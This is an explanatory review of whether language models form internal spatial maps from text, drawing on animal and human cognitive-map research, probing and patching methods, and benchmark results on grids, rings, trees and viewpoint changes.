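# Do language models build maps from spatial descriptions in text?

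## What would count as a map built from text?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that has learned from vast quantities of text to predict how a passage continues. A user can describe a place to it in words, such as a furnished room or a walk through some streets, and then ask where something is. A correct answer doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have built an internal spatial map (a map, for short), meaning a single representation of where things are relative to each other that it can use to answer many different questions. Or it may have used a narrower method that happens to work for that question.

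An example from *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of written walks, shows the difference. A walker starts at an apple, steps up to a banana, right to an orange, and down to a grape. If the walker then steps left, what is there?

Coordinates make the answer easy to check. Put the apple at (0,0) and let every step change one coordinate by 1:

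apple (0,0) → up → banana (0,1) → right → orange (1,1) → down → grape (1,0) → left → (0,0)

The walker is back at the apple. Recognising that a path has returned to a place already visited is called loop closure.

A model could output "apple" for at least three reasons. It could use position tracking, adding each move to a running total and storing only the starting object's name, which it outputs when the total returns to (0,0). It could output the first object named, which is correct whenever the walk ends where it began. Or it could store all four objects with their positions and look up the one at (0,0). The first two methods would fail on a walk that looped back to its second stop.

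Asking which direction the grape is from the banana separates them better. Subtracting the positions gives (1,0) − (0,1) = (1,−1), so the grape is one step right and one step down from the banana. The walk never took that diagonal. Guessing the first object doesn't answer this question, and neither does a running position of (0,0), which doesn't record where the banana was. A stored layout gives the answer directly. But a model could also answer correctly without having built a layout beforehand, by going back to the two moves between banana and grape once the question is asked and adding them up.

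### The cognitive map

Researchers who study navigation in animals have faced the same problem for eighty years. The American psychologist Edward Tolman gave the idea its usual name in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). Neuroscientists now generally take a cognitive map to be a representation of places and their relationships that stays the same wherever the animal happens to be. (Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading this later psychology back into Tolman's article badly distorts it.)

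Tolman's best-known evidence came from a 1946 experiment with two colleagues. They trained rats to reach food along a winding raised path, then blocked the path and offered 18 new ones fanning out from the same platform. One of these led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats whose choices they reported, 19 (36%) took it, about twice as many as took the next most popular path. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, not just a chain of turns.

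The result has rarely been replicated. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 13 published studies covering 47 experiments, and only 17% of the experiments found above-chance use of the shortcut. More often, the animals favoured paths next to the one they had trained on (32%) or showed no preference (26%). The original maze also had a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have chosen the shortcut without a map by running towards the light. Later experiments rarely found rats doing this, but in the two human studies that did find shortcutting, the participants relied heavily on a visual cue. A single right choice on a single kind of trial, such as "apple", is therefore weak evidence for a map.

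*Metric information in cognitive maps* (Baumann and Mallot, 2023) distinguishes route knowledge, which lets an animal follow paths it has learned, from a map, which lets it infer new routes and shortcuts from those paths. A map can take different forms. It may assign coordinates to every place, as a satellite image does, or it may be a graph, a network recording which places connect directly to which, as on a subway map. The pattern of connections is the layout's topology. A graph can also yield shortcuts if its connections are labelled with distances and angles, because adding up the steps between two places gives the direct distance and direction from one to the other.

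People seem to learn something like this. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let participants explore a new environment freely and found that the routes they took most often to a target were ones they had never travelled while learning. Participants also tended to pick the shortest route by distance, which they could not have worked out from a list of connections alone.

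People's mental maps are rough, whatever their format. Baumann and Mallot cite experiments in which people pointing out shortcuts from memory erred by more than 90 degrees. They also reanalysed data from a virtual-reality maze in which hidden "wormholes" moved walkers elsewhere and turned them by 90 degrees, so no flat map could fit it. Only one of fifty participants reported anything odd. The maze's designers had concluded that people store a labelled graph, but Baumann and Mallot showed that a distorted coordinate map predicted the participants' shortcuts equally well. So a language model's errors do not prove that it lacks a map, and its successes may be weak evidence of what form the map takes.

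### What readers build from a description

A reader of text may also remember the sentences without ever working out the layout of the place. Mani and Johnson-Laird tested this in 1982, in an experiment that *Memory for mental models of spatial descriptions* (Payne, 1993) describes in detail. Participants might read that a bookshelf stands left of a chair, a table right of the chair, a sideboard in front of the bookshelf and a bed in front of the chair. Only one arrangement fits, so the description is determinate. If the description instead says that the table is right of the bookshelf, the table could stand between the bookshelf and the chair or on the far side of the chair, so the description is indeterminate.

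Each participant judged whether diagrams matched eight such descriptions, half determinate and half indeterminate, and then took a surprise memory test. They ranked four descriptions by resemblance to what they had read: the original, a different description of the same layout, and two descriptions of other layouts. They ranked both accurate descriptions above the inaccurate ones 88% of the time after determinate descriptions, against 58% after indeterminate ones. Memory for the exact wording was better after indeterminate descriptions, with 88% ranking the original above its equivalent, against 68% after determinate ones. Mani and Johnson-Laird inferred that readers build a model of the layout when the text permits one and otherwise remember the words.

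Payne ran three experiments with the same design and did not find the crossover in any of them. He proposed that people remember the operations they used to put the layout together, and in his third experiment recognition was worse when the sentences came back in a new order. Payne accepted that readers use spatial models while they are reading, but doubted whether the model is what they keep afterwards.

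Taylor and Tversky (1992) report the firmer result in *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions*, and it is more directly relevant to language models. They invented four places (a resort area, a small town, a zoo and a convention centre), each with 11 to 15 landmarks, and wrote two descriptions of each. The route description takes the reader on a tour, in which the gas station is on your immediate left as you turn left off the highway. The survey description gives the view from above and puts the gas station at the northwest corner of two roads. Route descriptions are egocentric, meaning that they give positions relative to an observer (left, behind). Survey descriptions are allocentric, meaning that they use directions that hold for any observer, such as north.

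Readers then judged statements true or false. They were quicker and more accurate on sentences taken from the text they had read, as expected if they also remembered the wording. The key test was statements that neither text contained. On these, both tour readers and overview readers generally did as well on north-and-south statements as on left-and-right ones. This pattern held across four experiments with only small exceptions. In the first experiment, participants also drew maps from memory, making on average 0.68 errors after an overview and 1.31 after a tour, out of a possible 12.5. In the last, participants drew accurate maps even though they hadn't known they would be asked to draw. Taylor and Tversky compared the mental models readers had built to an architect's scale model of a town, which can be viewed from any side.

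They limited their claim because their texts were coherent and determinate, and described broad relations such as "north of", never exact distances. Readers may also not work out many spatial relations until they need them. Langston, Kramer and Glenberg, in *The Representation of Space in Mental Models derived from Text*, gave people a description of a loop almost identical to the apple walk. Sam puts a castle in an aquarium, a diver to the right of the castle, a rock under the diver and some seaweed to the left of the rock. The seaweed is directly below the castle, although no sentence says so. If readers noticed this automatically, the castle should have come to mind faster when they read about the seaweed. Seven experiments gave no consistent evidence of this. Langston and colleagues concluded that readers can form spatial representations but do not automatically register every relation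 those representations imply.

### What a map should support

These studies suggest that if a language model has built a map, its answers should agree with one another. If it puts the grape down and to the right of the banana, it should put the banana up and to the left of the grape, and its answers should stay the same when the questions are reworded. It should also be able to answer questions whose answers the description doesn't state, as Taylor and Tversky's readers did.

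A model with a map should also be able to find shortcuts. Suppose a walk goes up twice, right once and down twice. After these five steps, the walker is one step to the right of the start, and the model should be able to identify a single step left as the way back.

Another test is a change of viewpoint. Someone standing at the banana and facing the orange has the apple on their right, while someone at the orange facing the banana has the grape on their left. Neither fact appears in the walk, which uses only up, down, left and right on the page. To work them out, the model has to convert an allocentric layout (fixed to the page) into an egocentric one (relative to the person).

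A model could pass any one of these tests with a method specific to that test. Passing all of them on the same layout is harder to explain unless the answers have a common source. Still, a model might recompute each answer from the text, and if it did so well enough, its answers would match those of a model with a stored map.

Invented layouts suit this work because the experimenter wrote them and so knows the right answer to every question. Yamada and colleagues fill their grids with randomly chosen object names, so a model can't work out the positions from what it has learned about fruit or furniture. Real geography is much less clean because texts mention neighbouring cities together. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough picture of the world's geography. An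 invented description must also fit only one layout. *Dealing with indeterminacy in spatial descriptions* (2008) gives the simplest example of one that doesn't. "B is left of A" and "C is left of A" fit both the order C B A and the order B C A. People tend to settle on one of the two, and a marking scheme that accepted only the other would count a sensible answer as wrong.

### Looking inside a model

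An experimenter who knows the layout can also look for it inside the model. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes how the model processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then updates every token's vector, partly through attention, which retrieves information from earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "grape" can carry information about much more than the word itself, perhaps including where the grape is.

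A linear probe is a simple way to find out. The researcher collects hidden states from many descriptions, along with the true coordinates of the objects, and fits a weighted sum that predicts one from the other:

x̂ = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, x̂ is the predicted coordinate, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. The researcher then tries the probe on descriptions that played no part in the fitting. The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the coordinate that the probe predicts:

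R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the true coordinate and x̄ its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Evidence about maps in language models therefore comes in three kinds. Behavioural evidence consists of the model's answers. Decoding evidence shows that a probe can recover the layout from the hidden states. For causal evidence, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the answers change. They may remove a component (ablation), copy in a state from a run on different text (patching) or add a chosen vector (steering). For example, they could shift the hidden state at "grape" so that the probe places the grape directly above the banana. If the model's answer changes to "up", the model was using that information. If the answer stays "down and to the right", the information was in the hidden states but did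 not affect the answer to this task.

Li and colleagues explain why neither of the first two kinds is enough alone. A program that looked up every possible sequence of moves in a table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, but few people would say that it had a model of the game. Probing can also mislead. Hidden states are so long that some weighted sum may well pick out a simple fact that the rest of the network ignores. The fact may also have been in the input already. A probe that recovers "row 2" from a description containing the words "row 2" has found little more than a copy, whereas a description of a walk gives only moves, and something has to add them up before there are coordinates to find. Li and colleagues therefore require an equally simple probe to fail on the raw input before anyone says that the network learned the representation.

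Their example of causal evidence comes from a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text. Othello-GPT, a network that produces legal moves in the board game Othello, is closer to the spatial case. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites it as a system in which linear probes can recover the state of the board and interventions show that the moves depend on it. Li and colleagues note that later work found the network also relies on a variety of brittle rules of thumb, so a model can have a map and use it only some of the time.

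Interventions can also test the alternative that the grape question could not rule out, that a model pieces its answer together on demand. Qin and colleagues tested 11 models on family trees, orderings and other relations, though not on places. One prompt said that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, which makes Carol Alice's granddaughter. Another said that Alice has a mother Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, which makes Carol Alice's sister. The researchers took the hidden states for the second statement from the "sister" prompt and patched them into the "granddaughter" prompt. If the models had worked out how Carol was related to Alice while reading, the patched states should have changed the answer to "sister". The models mostly still answered as though Carol were the granddaughter. They had stored the links separately and joined them when asked, although in some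 conditions, mainly with family trees, the answers shifted towards "sister".

Those links were more than remembered sentences. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the first mention of Beth with the state for Eve, a daughter in a different family. The models then treated Eve as both Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, even though the sentence about Carol still named Beth. The models had merged the two mentions of Beth into one node in a graph. Loop closure does the same for a walk, since a list of moves becomes a layout only when the place reached by the final step to the left is treated as the place with the apple. A model with such a graph could find the grape from the banana by following links, and it would have a map without having computed any coordinates.

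## How well do models follow described walks on grids, rings and trees?

The apple walk comes from the benchmark that Yamada and colleagues built in 2023 to compare how models handle layouts of different shapes. They tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and CodeLlama, a related 34-billion-parameter model trained on program code. These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The differences between layouts are still informative because later benchmarks have mostly used square grids.

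### How the questions work

A program wrote the questions using object names from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so a box turtle might be next to a table lamp. The program then took a random walk, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighbouring place, and named the object at each new place. As in the apple walk, the question came when the path closed a loop.

Yamada and colleagues used five topologies. On the square grid, the walker moves up, down, left or right. On the triangular grid, it moves left, right or along one of four diagonals. On the hexagonal grid, it moves along the sides of six-sided tiles, with at most three ways out of any corner. The ring is a circle of dots. The tree is a hierarchy of parents and children. It has no loops to close and needed its own questions.

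A move on the ring could cover many dots at once. Number the dots of a 12-dot ring from 0 at the top, going clockwise, and one of the published questions runs like this:

milk can (0) → back 4 → mushroom (8) → back 9 → spotlight (11) → back 1 → shopping basket (10) → back 5 → safety pin (5) → back 8 → poke bonnet (9) → forward 10 → schnauzer (7) → back 6 → shovel (1) → forward 4 → ?

The last move lands on 5, so the answer is the safety pin. Finding it requires clock arithmetic and remembering which object had which number. Yamada and colleagues note that a walker who can jump any distance can in effect reach every dot directly from every other. A good score on the ring would therefore be weak evidence that a model knows which dots are neighbours.

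The models were instructed to answer without explanation, so they could not work through the moves in writing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the correct one, and where several objects were correct, the model had to list them all.

In the main comparison, every walk had eight moves and passed eight objects, so picking one of them at random would score 0.125. On the square grid, a guesser could score 0.25 by ruling out half the objects. Any loop there has an even number of moves, because every step up needs a step down and every step left needs a step right, so after eight moves the walker can only be back at the first, third, fifth or seventh object.

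### GPT-4 against 18 people

Yamada and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to people they recruited online. Twenty-three people finished the test. The researchers excluded five who got more than one of four easy check questions wrong, which left 18 people and 180 answers.

| Layout | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid, 3 by 3 places | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Ring of 12 dots | 0.22 | 0.78 |
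| Triangular grid, three rows of tiles | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Hexagonal grid, three tiles | 0.05 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 scored highest. Llama 2 70B and CodeLlama showed a similar pattern with lower scores, GPT-3.5 scored below chance on all four layouts, and the two smaller Llama 2 models got almost nothing right.

GPT-4's hexagon score is also below chance, so its errors were systematic. On three hexagonal tiles, the shortest loop has six moves and the next shortest has ten. An eight-move walk must therefore end at the third object, or at the seventh if the last move reverses the one before. When GPT-4 was wrong, it often named the first object, where such a walk can never end.

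Each human score is based on 41 to 48 answers, so some could be off by about 0.15 in either direction. When the researchers excluded only the one person who had failed the square-grid check, the hexagon score fell to 0.36 and the triangle score to 0.48.

The comparison was also uneven because people had about two minutes a question and could work through the moves, whereas GPT-4 had to answer immediately. Yamada and colleagues made only small attempts to let models work in writing. GPT-3.5 improved on a three-dot ring when the prompt included worked examples, but the gain levelled off after about three. CodeLlama did no better when it wrote a program to trace the walk (0.20, against 0.25 without one), because its programs often moved in the wrong direction.

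### Walk length and shape

To separate the effect of a layout's shape from the effect of a long walk, Yamada and colleagues collected 6,100 GPT-4 answers on layouts and walks of different sizes and fitted a logistic regression. This method estimates the probability p of a right answer from several features at once. It adds up their effects on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero when p is 0.5 and rise as p does. The fitted equation was:

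ln(p / (1 − p)) = 3.448 − 0.345 × steps − 0.002 × edges − c

Here edges are the direct connections between places, and c is a penalty for the shape: 0 for the square grid, 1.820 for the triangular grid, 2.117 for the ring and 2.327 for the hexagonal grid.

A 3 by 3 square grid has 12 edges. With eight steps, the log-odds are 3.448 − 0.024 − 2.760 = 0.664, which is a probability of 0.66, close to the 0.69 that GPT-4 scored. Changing the type to hexagon lowers the log-odds by 2.327, which gives a probability of about 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.24 for the triangular grid and 0.19 for the ring, each within a few points of the observed score.

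The estimate for the hexagon is three times GPT-4's actual score of 0.05. One likely reason is that the equation applies the same penalty for each extra step on every shape. A six-move trip around a single hexagonal tile ends at the first object, so a model that tends to name the first object would do well on it, but that answer is always wrong after eight moves.

Each extra step multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 0.71. Switching from a square to a hexagonal grid lowered GPT-4's odds about as much as adding seven steps.

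The number of edges had no detectable effect. That makes sense if GPT-4 used only the places along the path, since the rest of the grid never appears in the text. This result doesn't show whether GPT-4 stored those places as a map or only kept a list of them and updated its current position.

### Why was the square grid easier?

Yamada and colleagues suggest that models do better on square grids than on triangular or hexagonal ones because square grids are more familiar. Tables, city street grids and programs that search square mazes are common in text, while triangular and hexagonal grids are rare. People also did best on the square grid and worst on the hexagonal one, which fits this explanation.

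Harder arithmetic doesn't explain the pattern well, because both GPT-4 and the human participants did better on the triangular grid than on the hexagonal one, even though the triangular grid should be harder. On a square or hexagonal grid, a walk has returned to its start when every move is cancelled by an opposite move. For example, a trip around a hexagonal tile uses each of the six directions once. This rule fails on a triangular grid, where going right, then up-left, then down-left returns to the start without any pair of opposite moves.

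The models could also have misunderstood the descriptions, which used phrases such as "pointy-topped regular hexagonal tile map". Yamada and colleagues tried a fuller wording that explained the tiling and how many directions lead out of each corner. GPT-4's score rose from 0.046 to 0.088 on hexagonal grids and from 0.204 to 0.238 on triangular ones, but the researchers judged both gains to be within the margin of error.

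Turning the square grid by 45 degrees makes it look like a diamond but leaves its topology unchanged. Yamada and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 0.66 on the turned grid and 0.71 on the upright one in this comparison. The drop is so small that a habit tied to upright tables can't account for most of GPT-4's advantage on square grids. The researchers concluded that the advantage comes from having two axes. On either grid, a model can keep its position as two numbers and change one at each step. That would make it easy both to track position and to build a coordinate map, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

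Familiarity does not easily explain the ring result. Clocks and other circles are common in text, and people scored 0.78, but GPT-4 scored 0.22. The large jumps may explain the low score, since each one requires a sum that wraps around at 12, and GPT-4 had to do eight of them without writing anything down. Familiarity remains a reasonable guess for the other shapes, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it directly because the company has not fully disclosed GPT-4's training data.

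### Stating the whole layout first

These walks are local descriptions, which reveal places one step at a time. Yamada and colleagues also tried global descriptions, which state the whole layout before the walk begins. One of them fills a 3 by 3 grid like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| tiger | rifle | English setter |
| soup bowl | mongoose | ski |
| stopwatch | bow | wolf spider |

The model received this grid as text, with one sentence for each row. The walk in the question started at the soup bowl and went down, right, right and up, which leads to the ski.

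This is a better test of a map than the local version. The walk passes the stopwatch, the bow and the wolf spider without naming them, so the model has to work out from the two rows that the stopwatch is below the soup bowl. In the local version, the text named the right answer when the walker first reached that place.

GPT-4 did worse with global descriptions than with local ones on both the square grid and the ring. On the square grid, it scored 0.57 with global descriptions, compared with about 0.7 with local ones. Llama 2 70B scored only 0.04. Seeing the full map gave these models more to keep track of, although the researchers had thought it might help.

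The order of the listing mattered too. Yamada and colleagues described 3 by 3 grids to GPT-4 in four ways:

| Listing | What the model read | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Row by row | The objects in each row, from left to right | 0.572 |
| Random | Each object with its coordinates, in shuffled order | 0.495 |
| Snake | A walk along one row, then back along the next | 0.440 |
| Snake with coordinates | The same walk, with coordinates after each step | 0.525 |

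They suggest that GPT-4 stored the layout as something like a dictionary that links each row number or pair of coordinates to its objects. A row-by-row or shuffled list gives these positions directly, but the snake gives only moves, which the model has to add up before it can look anything up. Adding coordinates to the snake raised the score by 0.085, as this idea predicts, although scores on the two snake versions varied by about 0.05 from run to run.

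All four listings fully describe the same kind of grid. If GPT-4 had reliably built the same sort of map from each, the walk that followed should have been equally easy every time. The gain from added coordinates suggests that GPT-4 often failed to work out the coordinates from the moves. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models, which were highly accurate on mazes only when the text listed which cells connect.

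### Trees

For the tree, Yamada and colleagues gave the whole hierarchy first and then asked about family relationships. In one example, a great white shark has two children, a garter snake and a Gila monster. The garter snake's children are a jigsaw puzzle and a moped, and the Gila monster's are a Christmas stocking and a horse-drawn vehicle. The model had to name the moped's cousins, which meant going up two links to the shark and then down two to the Christmas stocking and the horse-drawn vehicle. A model that named only one cousin got no credit.

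GPT-4 scored 0.51 when the text described the tree one branch at a time, and 0.56 when it described the tree one generation at a time. The order also made little difference to the other models, which scored between 0.25 and 0.35.

The researchers compared the tree with a square grid and a ring, each with nine places, using four-step questions and global descriptions. GPT-4 did best on the square, then the tree, then the ring. Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 models did better on the tree than on the square.

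This may be because the tree description includes every link, while the row-by-row grid description leaves out which objects are above or below each other. A model can answer questions about the tree by following links one at a time, much as the models in Qin and colleagues' experiments joined stored family relationships when asked. The weaker models could often follow links given in the text, but they had more trouble with links they had to infer from the layout.

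### Working out the size of a grid

Yamada and colleagues also described a walk that visited every place in a rectangle and asked for the rectangle's height and width. A model could find the answer from a coordinate map, but it could also do so without one by tracking the current position and the furthest the walk had reached in each direction.

GPT-4 was right 61% of the time on 3 by 4 rectangles but 10% on 2 by 6 rectangles. Both have 12 places and take at least 11 moves to walk through, so the length of the text can't easily explain the gap. On rectangles with 24 places, its accuracy was 16% for 4 by 6, 2% for 3 by 8 and 0.5% for 2 by 12. The other models could not do the task at all.

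GPT-4 may have leaned towards guessing nearly square shapes, which would be right more often for 3 by 4 rectangles than for 2 by 6 ones. Results on the 3 by 4 rectangles also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points. GPT-4 generally did better when the text named an object at each place than when it gave only the moves, even though the names add no geometric information.

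These failures suggest that GPT-4 did not have a full coordinate map of each walk, because a model with the positions of all 12 places would not mistake a long, thin rectangle for another shape nine times out of ten. GPT-4 could still have kept a partial record good enough to close a short loop.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the ring, triangle and hexagon questions on models from 2025 or 2026. A rerun would be easy because the question files are public in *SpatialEvalLLM*, a dataset Yamada posted on Hugging Face. Newer tests cover related tasks, mostly on square grids.

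The fullest of these is the dataset released in March with *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026). Its navigation task gives a model a starting point and up to four moves and asks for the final coordinates. In one version, the directions are fixed, so "right" always increases x. In the other, they are egocentric, and the walker turns to face the way it moves. From (0,0), "right 2, forward 1" leads to (2,1) with fixed directions but to (3,0) with egocentric ones, because the walker is already facing right when it goes forward.

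The models saw one worked example with its reasoning and could write out their own reasoning. With fixed directions on a flat grid, even the six smallest models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, scored between 0.88 and 1.00. With egocentric directions, the same six scored between 0.09 and 0.33, while among the larger models, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.49, GPT-4o 0.71 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.00.

Mistakes built up with each turn. GPT-4o got every one-move egocentric walk right but only 44% of four-move walks, and Qwen2.5-72B fell from 100% to 12%. Sidhu and Hockenmaier read the models' written reasoning and found that a model would often work out the new heading correctly, then make the next move as if it still faced the original direction. Arithmetic rarely caused the mistakes.

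They also reversed the task, giving the path as coordinates and asking for the instructions. GPT-4o scored 0.89 with fixed directions and 0.67 with egocentric ones. When the path was given in compass directions instead of coordinates, GPT-4o converted them to left and right with 93% accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00 on all three tasks.

The dataset has two more tasks:

- **Locating objects.** The model gets the coordinates of some blocks and of a viewer, and says where one block is. The score is the overlap between its direction words and the correct ones. GPT-4o scored 96 out of 100 when the answer was relative to the viewer, and Gemini 100. When the answer was relative to another block, as the viewer would see it, they scored 65.5 and 93. (Sidhu and Hockenmaier call this second version allocentric, although it still depends on the viewer.) Many models said that a block standing between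 the viewer and the reference block was behind the reference block.
- **Recognising structures.** The model gets a list of coloured blocks with their coordinates and describes what they form, such as a row, a column or a cube. On naming the shapes, GPT-4o scored 53 out of 100 and Gemini 87.

Gemini also solved harder navigation problems, with much longer walks, fractional distances and turns that didn't line up with the axes. Sidhu and Hockenmaier accept this as spatial understanding, though they acknowledge that similar problems may have been in the model's training data. Gemini did less well when they combined the three tasks. It had to follow egocentric directions, then identify two structures from a single list of blocks and say where one was relative to the other. It scored 0.62 out of 1, sometimes confusing similar shapes or swapping front and back.

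The navigation scores are weak evidence about whether models build maps, because the task only requires tracking position. The model doesn't have to remember objects along the way or notice when it returns to an earlier place. A model can also learn such a task directly from examples. Sidhu and Hockenmaier trained Flan-T5, a language model with fewer than a billion parameters, on 3,000 examples. It then wrote egocentric instructions with 95% accuracy, well above GPT-4o.

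Following moves on a square grid is now easy for strong models on other benchmarks too. In *One Cognitive Loop Is Enough*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 5 to 15 compass moves and asked them to pick the end point from four options. Eleven of the twelve off-the-shelf models they tested chose correctly 94% to 99% of the time.

Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a leaderboard that the company has since archived, used much longer sequences of 10 to 200 actions. Two or more objects moved and turned on a square board, which could also move and turn. An object that left the board on one side reappeared on the other, so every row and column worked like a ring. GPT-5.4 answered 99% of the questions correctly, o3 77% and GPT-4.1 15%.

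Bai and colleagues also tested a ring more directly, placing a target behind one door in a circle of coloured doors. After each rotation, the model read the new order of colours and chose the target's position from four options. OpenAI's o3 scored 99.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.0%, but GPT-5, which the researchers list as a non-reasoning model, scored 47.1%. A reasoning model is one trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. The task is easier to solve without a map than Yamada's ring, because the text restates the whole circle every time, so a model can find the target by matching the old list of colours against the new one.

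Models seem to find it harder to work out a route than to follow one. *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs* (Ithivatana and Bennett, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini followed short and moderately long instructions accurately and did worse on long ones. Its accuracy fell much more sharply when it had to find a shortest route itself. A model can follow directions just by keeping track of its position, but to plan a route it must also know how the places connect and search the possible paths, so it could fail at planning even with a good map.

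## How well do models handle room layouts, compass directions and changes of viewpoint?

Descriptions of rooms, unlike descriptions of walks, usually don't follow a sequence, so the reader has to work out which statements to combine. For example, a text may put a lamp beside a sofa and, three sentences later, put the sofa opposite a window. A question about what someone on the sofa would see to their left also requires a change of viewpoint. On tests of combining statements and changing viewpoint, models mostly do well on facts that the text states and badly on facts they have to work out, though some of the worst scores come from questions that look faulty.

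### Joining stated relations

*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) is a widely used test of joining spatial relations. A program links objects named by letters into a chain of up to ten relations. It turns each relation into a sentence, using templates that crowdworkers wrote, and shuffles the sentences. The task is to give one object's position relative to another. There are nine possible answers (eight directions and "overlap"), so random guessing scores about 11%.

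A three-step story might read: "M is above K. T is to the lower right of M. K is to the right of J." Where is T relative to J? Each relation is an offset, a pair of numbers for steps right and steps up, and the solution is to put the relations in order and add their offsets:

| Link | Relation | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| J to K | right | (1, 0) |
| K to M | above | (0, 1) |
| M to T | lower right | (1, −1) |
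| J to T | sum | (2, 0) |

The total is two steps right and none up, so T is to the right of J. The answer depends only on the signs of the two numbers.

This works only because every relation in StepGame has one fixed angle and distance. If "above" could mean three steps up, T would be to the upper right of J. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) notes that StepGame's design gives every question a unique answer but limits how complex the problems can be.

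Once the sentences are in order, a model can answer by keeping a running total, so a high score is no better evidence of a map here than on the described walks. The model must also find which sentence comes next, and Shi and colleagues made that harder by adding irrelevant sentences to the test stories. Their best system, a small network they designed for the task and trained on stories of up to five steps, scored 85.8% on one-step stories and 21.5% on ten-step stories.

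Part of that fall may have come from errors in the dataset. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) found in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* that 14 of the 214 sentence templates did not match the relation they were meant to express. Some swapped the two objects. Another, "to the right and above at an angle of about 45 degrees", was used for three different diagonals. Even without the irrelevant sentences, 8% of one-step stories and 54% of ten-step stories contained a sentence from a faulty template, so a model that read every word correctly could still be marked wrong, especially on long stories.

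After correcting or removing the faulty sentences, Li, Hogg and Cohn found that GPT-4 scored 100% on one-step questions when it answered directly, but only 25% on ten-step questions. Its ten-step score rose to 65% when it found each link and wrote down the coordinates as it went, and to 95% when it first searched for a chain of sentences connecting the two objects and then worked out the coordinates. Each score comes from only 20 questions, so one answer changes a score by five points, but the differences between methods at ten steps are much larger than that.

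A version of GPT-3 translated the individual sentences into formal relations for a logic program, which added the offsets. Together they made two mistakes in 1,000 questions, so understanding the sentences was not the obstacle. GPT-4 had difficulty ordering and adding ten relations without writing anything down. When it did write coordinates, it could consult that written layout, so its answers don't show whether it also had an internal one.

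Small models still do badly on StepGame. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) reports that one small model scored 14.2% before any extra training. Eleven versions trained on single-step questions about compass directions scored between 12.7% and 14.9%. Training on a composition table, which lists what follows from combining relations, raised the score to 18.4%. The paper concludes that the model learned sentence patterns and did not build spatial representations. The scores fit that conclusion, but a model that stored relations correctly and could not chain them could also produce them.

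*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports baseline scores of 32.4% on five-step problems and 19.2% on nine-step problems. These scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest models perform. On SpaRTUN, another benchmark of spatial relations described in text, *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 reasoned well from text alone.

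### Why is a change of viewpoint harder?

Joining relations gives a layout that is the same for everyone in the room. An observer's view depends on where they stand and which way they face. Suppose a room has a lamp at (1,3) and a sofa at (3,2), with the first number increasing to the east and the second to the north. Someone sits on the sofa facing west. Saying where the lamp is in the room takes one lookup. Saying where it is for the person on the sofa takes four steps:

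1. Look up the positions of the lamp and the person.
2. Subtract the person's position from the lamp's: (1,3) − (3,2) = (−2,1). The lamp is two steps west and one step north of the person.
3. Rotate that offset into the person's own directions. If the offset is (dx, dy) and the person faces (fx, fy), then:

   ahead = dx × fx + dy × fy

   right = dx × fy − dy × fx

West is (−1,0), so the lamp is (−2)(−1) + (1)(0) = 2 steps ahead and (−2)(0) − (1)(−1) = 1 step to the right.
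4. In words, the lamp is ahead and to the right.

If the person turns to face east, both numbers change sign. The lamp is now behind them and to the left, though it hasn't moved. A model that gets the heading wrong will still produce a plausible direction. This happened in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, where models worked out a new heading and then moved as if they had not turned.

The description may also imply the heading rather than state it, for example by putting the person "opposite the window". The model must then find the window before it can start on step 3.

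A model could store a room's layout perfectly and still fail to rotate it to someone's viewpoint, so a wrong answer about what that person sees is weak evidence that the model has no map.

### A hundred simulated houses

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests changes of viewpoint alongside simpler and more complex questions. Its benchmark, MentalMap, released in May, describes 100 houses from ProcTHOR, a program that generates furnished homes for simulated robots. The descriptions are in English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Arabic, Thai and German, and the same facts are also given as structured text. A full run scores each model on 47,550 items.

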